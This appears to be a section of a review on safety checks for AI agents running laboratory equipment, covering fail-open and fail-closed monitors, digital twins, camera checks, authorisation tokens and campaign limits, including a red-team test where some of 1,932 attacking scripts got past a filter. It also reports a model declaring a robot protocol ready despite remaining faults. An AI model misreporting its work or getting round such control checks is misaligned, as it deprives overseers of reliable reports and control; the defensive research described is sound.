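### How a fixed rule discarded valid objections

Part of ChemConsensus's trouble came from a deterministic rule. After the specialists had reported, another model, the arbiter, proposed a verdict, but the rule produced the final one. It dropped as unsupported any objection that wasn't correctly linked to a laboratory record or a published requirement. If no objections were left, it approved the plan.

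In one case, the planned temperature, reaction time and reagent amounts were all lower than the published procedure required. The arbiter recommended rejection and gave two reasons, but the program approved the plan. Zhang and colleagues then reran the rule with the same specialist reports, replacing the arbiter's recommendation with each possible verdict, and the program approved the plan every time.

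This rule treated a badly documented objection as if nobody had objected. Requiring evidence is reasonable, since models sometimes invent problems, but the rule was especially unsuited to missing facts. If the objection is that nobody recorded a concentration, there may be no record to cite. Among the 27 cases with a missing fact that both ChemConsensus and the single model completed, ChemConsensus approved 12 and rejected 11.

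The program failed open, meaning that it approved a plan because it found no problems, when it should have approved only if every required fact was present and acceptable. A checker that uses no language models can have the same flaw, as LabGuard does when it passes unlisted pairs of chemicals.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of ChemConsensus that kept the arbiter's objections. On a small set of development cases, wrong approvals fell from 3 of 6 to 1, but the number of sound plans held back rose from 1 of 4 to 3, so some of the objections discarded by the original version were evidently unfounded. Because the rule was deterministic, the team could find the fault by replaying a single case without calling a model again.

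### Failing closed on sensor readings

Facts can also go missing during a run, when a sensor disconnects or stops updating. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime monitor that fails closed in such cases. Every reading carries a timestamp and a quality flag, and if the software fills a gap with an estimate, the estimate keeps the flag. The monitor calculates how far temperature, force and distance are from their limits, and divides each margin by a fixed scale to make them comparable.

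The monitor blocks pending actions if the smallest margin falls below a set threshold. It also blocks them if a reading it needs for safety is invalid or out of date, even if the margin looks large. For example, if the limit is 80 °C and the last reading, taken ten minutes ago, was 50 °C, the monitor does not use 50 °C as the vessel's current temperature.

The design also has a third verdict, "undecided". Suppose the temperature must stay below a limit throughout an hour-long wait. A reading above the limit after 20 minutes would show that the requirement had been violated, but 20 minutes of safe readings cannot show that the remaining 40 will be safe. The monitor therefore leaves the requirement undecided and does not accept a predicted temperature as proof.

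Because the checker fails closed, a loose cable can interrupt a harmless experiment. Stopping is not always safe, so the design includes a response that the laboratory sets up in advance. The design might not catch a sensor that is stuck at 50 °C but keeps sending new readings, because the readings look current. The team has not yet validated the design on real equipment.

### What a simulation can predict

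A simulation can supply facts about steps that have not happened yet, such as where a plate will be and whether a door will be open. PRISM's digital twin does this for the robots at Argonne National Laboratory. Hsu and colleagues tested six models from 2025 on turning a plan for a PCR experiment into robot commands. Five of the six left out the commands to open two of the devices before the arm put a plate inside. In the twin, the plate hit a virtual lid, but the same kind of mistake broke real doors at the Hein Lab.

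GPT-5's commands passed the first time, and the other models needed two or three attempts. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected every instance of the mistake after a single error message. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the instance in the message, so the next simulation stopped at the next closed device.

Hsu and colleagues also switched the simulation off and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check its own work on a harder plan, in which two plates would end up in the same plate reader. The model detected the conflict and moved the first plate to a transfer station. On a second review, it found that this move blocked the second plate, so it changed the route again. It then declared the protocol ready, although the arm would still have pushed plates into closed devices and held some at the wrong angle. This test covered only one model and one plan, but it illustrates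 how a model can resolve a difficult routing conflict and still miss a simpler problem, such as a closed lid.

The twin also misses some errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite eventually produced commands that passed every check but left the seal on the plate when the plate reader measured it. The twin had no check for this, and a researcher had to point it out. Besides leaving out liquids and reactions, the twin does not cover what happens inside a pipette tip, as Setty and colleagues note. It also stops checking once the real run starts.

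The twin's predictions also depend on its starting layout, which the researchers set by measuring the room and placing the virtual robots to match. If someone leaves a plate in the real plate reader, the twin will presumably still show the reader as empty.

### A camera on the pipette

Sensors can correct the checker's facts during a run. The OT-2 pipetting robot has no sensor that detects whether liquid has entered or left a tip, so if it dispenses only half of a sample, it still reports the command as complete. Robots that cost $100,000 to $300,000 can detect such failures from the pressure in the pipette. To detect them on the OT-2, Setty and colleagues added a webcam to AEGIS, which also checks robot code against assay rules.

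The software takes four pictures for each well, as the tip draws up liquid, carries it, releases it and lifts away. It crops each picture to a 48 × 48-pixel square around the tip, so one well becomes 4 × 48 × 48 = 9,216 numbers. Principal component analysis reduced the pictures of 26 normal wells to 15 basic patterns. The software tries to rebuild each new well's pictures from a mixture of these patterns, and a poor match suggests that something went wrong.

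In tests on recorded runs, using plates that the program had not learned from, it flagged 23 of 36 wells with planted failures (64%) and 6 of 10 normal wells (60%), so an alarm was almost no evidence of a failure. Its F1 score was 0.71, but flagging every well would have scored 0.88. However, a failed well had a worse match than a normal one about 80% of the time, so much of the problem lay in setting the alarm threshold for each new plate rather than in the underlying measurements. With only ten normal wells, the false alarm rate is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 26% to 88%.

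The program detected 5 of 6 cases in which no liquid came out of the tip, but only 1 of 6 air bubbles. It was more likely to detect a partial dispense when more liquid was left behind. It detected only 31% of failures with a smaller pipette, whose tip takes up fewer pixels.

In live use, the program never stops the robot by itself. It sends unusual wells to a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which looks at the pictures and decides whether to pause. A second mode sends the model every well after the first six, which serve as examples of normal pipetting. The team planted one failure in each run and repeated each condition five times:

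| Failure | Liquid | Caught, default mode | Caught, model checks every well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Yellow dye | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Part of the liquid stays in the tip | Water | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Tip draws up nothing | Red dye | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| No tip on the pipette | Red dye | 5 of 5 | Not tested |

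Water is nearly invisible in a clear tip seen from the side. In the recorded tests, the program flagged 8 of 12 water failures, but it also flagged most normal wells, so this is weak evidence that it could see the failures. All the model's verdicts on water had medium or low confidence, which Setty and colleagues regard as an accurate reflection of the camera's limits. The robot continued anyway, so in practice an uncertain verdict counted as a pass. The researchers suggest measuring the wells from above after the run instead.

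The check for a missing tip is the most reliable part of the system, and it provides the kind of evidence RABIT lacked when an arm carried on without a vial. But even a correct alarm comes late. The robot stopped about 13 seconds after the failed dispense, because the camera and the model took 9.5 seconds and the robot then continued to the next point where it could pause. If a protocol uses the same tip for several wells, the next well may already be contaminated by then.

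### Cameras that watch for people and fires

RABIT has no information about where people are. *Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the University of Liverpool that collects this information. It uses colour and depth cameras to look for people without lab coats and people who may have collapsed, and infrared cameras to look for heat at chosen places, such as a hotplate. It puts questions like "Is the person standing?" to language models that can interpret images. If it detects a problem, it alerts staff and can freeze the laboratory's mobile robots or move them out of the way.

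The published version reports 88% for spotting hazards and 95% for deciding where to send the robots. Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of *Chemist Eye*, had given 97% and 95%. The first figure fell because the team added a harder test. In the original tests, each picture showed one person, and the better model, LLaVA-Phi3, judged 97.5% correctly for lab coats and 97% for posture. The new test used 900 pictures of up to three people, some of them partly hidden:

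| | Collapsed people detected | Others judged correctly | Missing lab coats detected | Worn lab coats judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 98% | 75% | 86% | 91% |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 97% | 83% | 77% | 89% |

LLaVA-Phi3 missed few people on the floor but raised a false alarm for 17% of the pictures in which nobody had collapsed. It also failed to detect nearly a quarter of the missing lab coats. The accidents in the pictures were staged.

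The two versions also give different sizes for the original tests. The preprint reports 2,000 pictures for the lab coat test alone, while the published version reports 400 for the lab coat and posture tests together. The smaller number fits the results better, because every accuracy figure is a multiple of 0.5%, as expected with 200 pictures per test.

In the tests with moving robots, a program first drew safety zones around the people and hazards, and gave the model only the locations outside them. With this list, GPT-4o mini, which the team added for the published version, chose well in 38 of 40 trials (95%). The two LLaVA models chose well in 63 of 80. Without any list of locations, they succeeded in only 20% to 60% of trials, depending on the model and the scenario, and sometimes sent a robot towards the fire. Much of the success therefore came from ordinary rules about distance.

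Munguia-Galeano and colleagues tested Chemist Eye on replayed recordings because they could not safely start a fire or stage a medical emergency near moving robots. The infrared camera reports heat in about 0.3 seconds, but a solvent fire can spread within seconds, before the robots have time to move. The team does not consider Chemist Eye ready for full-scale use as a safety system and intends it to supplement smoke detectors and emergency shutoffs.

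### Asking a person to confirm the record

Some facts are easiest to get from a person at the bench. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a laboratory where a named technician certifies what is on the robot's deck. The software logs every change of state with the time and the person or program responsible. Each entry includes digital fingerprints of the robot's complete state before and after the change, so anyone can later detect whether the log has been altered.

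The software also checks chemicals' CAS numbers, the standard identifiers for substances. The last digit of a CAS number is calculated from the others. Water is 7732-18-5, and if someone types 7723-18-5 by mistake, the software can reject the number because its last digit should be 4. It cannot detect when someone types the correct number for water but picks up a different bottle. Similarly, the log can show who certified the deck and when, but not whether they looked at it carefully.

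## Which commands may reach the equipment, and who may authorise them

Even with complete rules and correct facts, a checker protects only against commands that pass through it. RABIT, for example, does not check scripts that lack its logging program, or instruments that someone starts from the front panel.

This gap is fairly small when chemists write the scripts and want the protection. It matters more with an AI agent that writes and runs its own code, which may send a command by a route its designers did not expect. In 2026, several laboratories therefore separate proposing an action from carrying it out. The agent sends a request to other software, and only that software can command the equipment. The agent cannot omit the checks, as it could with the optional compatibility tools that Pires and colleagues gave their agent.

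### An agent that needs authorisation to measure

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes such an arrangement at the University of Toronto. The equipment is a liquid chromatography-mass spectrometry instrument, which separates the substances in a sample and measures the masses of their molecules. Researchers had prepared 28 wells by hand, 24 with different recipes for the same dye and four as controls. The agent chose which well to measure next, interpreted the results and looked for the best recipe.

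A person makes two decisions before the agent can start. One is to approve the campaign, which fixes its objective, the measurement method, the volume of each injection, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent may use. The other is to turn on a switch that lets the agent act. After that, the agent does not need approval for each measurement. If it asks to measure well E4, the request goes through these checks:

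1. **Campaign limits.** Software on the laboratory's server confirms that the request is complete, that the switch is on and that nobody has pressed the emergency stop. It also confirms that the campaign allows E4, that E4 is not already in the queue and that the budget has an injection left.
2. **Sample existence.** The database must contain a registered sample for E4, in a project that the responsible user has permission to access. The software then records the measurement as "submitted".
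3. **Instrument claim.** A program on the instrument's own computer reserves the instrument, so that two users cannot send it conflicting commands. It also checks the instrument's condition and whether the queue, which holds 20 runs, has space.
4. **Approved methods.** The same program compares the requested method with a list of methods that the laboratory has approved.
5. **Submission status.** The software immediately asks whether the run has started, so a failed launch doesn't go unnoticed.

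If a check fails, the agent receives an error message with the reason and can correct its request.

The program refuses any method that is not on the approved-method list, so a forgotten entry only causes a delay. The list also protects the data, because the results for two wells are comparable only if the instrument measured both in the same way. But approval covers only the instrument's settings, and the contents of the well could still be hazardous.

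### What the campaign tested

During the physical campaign, the agent called its software tools 465 times, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of the requests:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| Agent repeated an identical request | 3 |
| Well was already in the queue | 3 |
| Campaign already existed | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| Instrument's queue was full | 1 |
| Nobody had turned on the agent's permission to act | 1 |

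The checks refused 12 of 465 calls, but most of the calls were not attempts to start a measurement. Refusals were more common among those attempts. The agent successfully submitted 31 measurements, and the checks refused ten other attempts. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes. Later, the agent worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

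Most of the refusals prevented duplicates and scheduling conflicts, and only one stopped the agent from acting without permission. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its budget, so the campaign did not show whether those checks work. RABIT's developers tested each of their rules by deliberately breaking it, but Liu and colleagues report no comparable test. They also did not test the emergency stop, which is supposed to block new measurements but let any already under way finish.

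The limits were also easier to change than the design intended. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the team wrote the new number directly into the campaign's record, outside the approval process. The change was harmless because the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but a limit is not secure if its record can be edited without approval. Another 12 injections, most of them before the approval, did not count towards the limit.

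Liu and colleagues then replayed the campaign 23 times to test how well the agent chose wells when injections were limited. A simulated instrument returned the stored result for each well the agent selected. With one or two injections, the agent never found the best recipe. With four, it succeeded in two of three replays, and with eight or more, in all 14. Eight wells picked at random would include the best recipe only 29% of the time. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, and all the replays used the same plate.

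The injection budget also affected the agent's strategy. When the agent had enough injections for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best recipe only on the 21st injection, compared with about the seventh under tighter budgets. This was a single campaign, but it suggests that a limit set for safety or cost can also change how an agent chooses its experiments.

The replays used the same submission checks, but the published results are about the agent's choices, so they add no evidence about what the checks would stop. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical" because they control access to the instrument and do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. People designed the final plate with the agent's help and did all the pipetting, so the more dangerous work happened outside the system. The team suggests adding a chemical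 hazard assessment before anyone approves a campaign.

### Reviewed drivers, single-use tokens and a motion server

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) puts the boundary at the driver, the program that translates commands for a particular device. Engineers write a driver for each device, with a short list of commands such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume. The agent combines these commands into protocols but cannot change a driver during an experiment. Before a command reaches a device, PUDA checks that it exists, has all its inputs in the right form, and uses values within the allowed ranges. An agent may help improve a driver between experiments, but the new version needs a review before other agents can use it.

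Reviewing a driver once is much less work than reviewing every protocol that uses it. But checks on names and ranges treat each command separately, so a driver or a hardware interlock would have to stop an arm from hitting a closed door. Ren and colleagues write that several laboratories have used PUDA, but they don't report how many mistakes it stopped.

A fixed list of commands is too restrictive if the agent has to write new control code. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, wanted to let an agent write such code for quantum physics experiments that hold charged atoms in place with electric fields and control them with lasers. They ran the main experiments at Duke University and tested the connection to working equipment at the University of Maryland. In their system, a filter blocks every request without an authorisation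 token, a digital permit valid only for that exact request. If the agent changes even one voltage, it needs a new token.

The filter can issue a token itself after simulating the agent's script. It runs the script on software models of the devices and compares every frequency, amplitude and voltage with preset limits. If every value is within its limits, the filter issues a single-use token. If any value is outside its limits, the filter blocks the script. It also blocks the script, and refers it to a person, if the script uses a device that has no preset limits or if the simulation is inconclusive.

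Only a person can issue tokens for actions that might cause irreversible damage, or for instruments that the simulator does not cover. These tokens can allow repeated use, and the operator can revoke them at any time. The agent cannot use some equipment at all. The filter rejects any script that operates the device that releases oxygen, and the agent has no connection to the oven that supplies the atoms.

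The simulation checks only one path through a script. It always returns a light reading of zero, so it does not check any path the script would take only after a higher reading. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the guarantee to scripts whose hardware commands do not depend on measurements. Simulating every path would quickly become impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of measurements.

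This filter has had a much tougher test than the checks in Toronto. The team attacked it with 1,932 scripts. In its summary, *Can large language models (LLMs) safely run quantum experiments?*, the Maryland laboratory QLab reports that the filter approved all the legitimate calibration scripts and blocked every unsafe or disallowed request. QLab also acknowledges that some of the attacking scripts got through, partly because the operator's settings are supposed to cover those cases and partly because of gaps that remain open, so the first claim can't mean that the filter stopped every attack. Wang and colleagues designed it for agents that make mistakes or read misleading text, and do not claim that it would withstand a determined attacker.

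LabApprentice has the narrowest boundary of the three. Its motion server, which enforces the speed and joint limits described earlier, accepts movements only if the operator opened a gate when starting the server. It limits a straight-line move to 20 cm and halts the arm if the program that requested the movement disconnects. A stop command sent over a separate connection stays in force until the operator releases it. A permitted movement can still cause damage. The robot cracked a dish in one run, which the operator then ended.

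Xu and colleagues told the agent to ask the operator about anything unexpected or beyond the arm's reach. It asked 42 times over 18 runs, mostly for practical help such as connecting a cable or checking the bench. It asked only three times whether a step outside the instructions was allowed. This kind of review depends on the agent recognising that it should ask, whereas the token system stops the request even if the agent doesn't recognise the problem.

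The four designs leave different decisions to people:

| System | What people review or approve | What the automatic checks do not assess |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' agent | Each campaign's limits, once | Whether the chemistry is hazardous |
| PUDA | Driver code, and higher-risk actions if the laboratory requires approval | Whether the chemistry is safe |
| Wang and colleagues' filter | Device limits, sensitive actions and scripts the simulation cannot judge | Whether the experiment makes sense |
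| LabApprentice | Opening the gate, the agent's requests, and its stored notes between runs | What a vessel contains and whether it can withstand the grip |

### When every step is allowed but the purpose is harmful

All these checks are meant to prevent accidents, but they do not establish what an experiment is for. A command to heat a vial to 60 °C looks the same whether the product will be a medicine or a poison, and it can be within every limit in both cases. Checking against a list of known hazards, such as SciToolAgent's, may identify a dangerous substance, but not why someone wants it.

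AutoDNA, the Shanghai laboratory run by AI agents, has made this limit more pressing. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to a Chinese news report, *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), AutoDNA presents each instrument to the AI as a set of basic services, with a description of what the instrument can do and how to call it. Other software checks the programs, tracks the instruments' states and schedules their use. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, using 11,382 hardware operations.

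AutoDNA also tests the agents' instrument code in a simulation before running it. Turner writes that this might catch a mistake such as taking a measurement before the sample is in the instrument, but that screening for biological misuse requires a separate assessment of the proposed work. He draws on a commentary published alongside the *Nature* paper, in which James Zou writes that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and recommends screening experiments before they start. Operational safety here means preventing errors during a run, and biosecurity means preventing people from using biology to cause harm.

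The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks criticised AutoDNA for leaving people out once an experiment is set up. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments. Chen's wording suggests that the full plan was not yet in place.

Turner's concern is that a system like AutoDNA contains expertise that the person making the request may not have, which could open useful research to more people but also make harmful work easier. The published demonstrations do not show that AutoDNA could help a novice do something dangerous. As Turner points out, they involved only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals. People also built the laboratory and interpreted some of the results.

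Preventing accidents still has much in common with preventing misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that tracking dangerous materials and controlling who can reach them reduces the risk of both theft and accidents. The Toronto system already provides some of this by tying every action to an identified user, and the Duke system does so by keeping a permanent log of each authorisation. These records help establish who approved an experiment, but someone still has to judge its purpose before approving it.

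Campaign approval is a natural point for that judgement, because the reviewer can see the objective and the whole plan rather than a single command. The reviewer must also know enough to recognise a dangerous proposal. Turner recommends testing the complete system, with agents that can act as well as write text, to find out whether screening identifies risky or prohibited experiments before they run. Liu and colleagues did not test this in their campaign, since the approval step covered a single known reaction that they themselves wanted to study.
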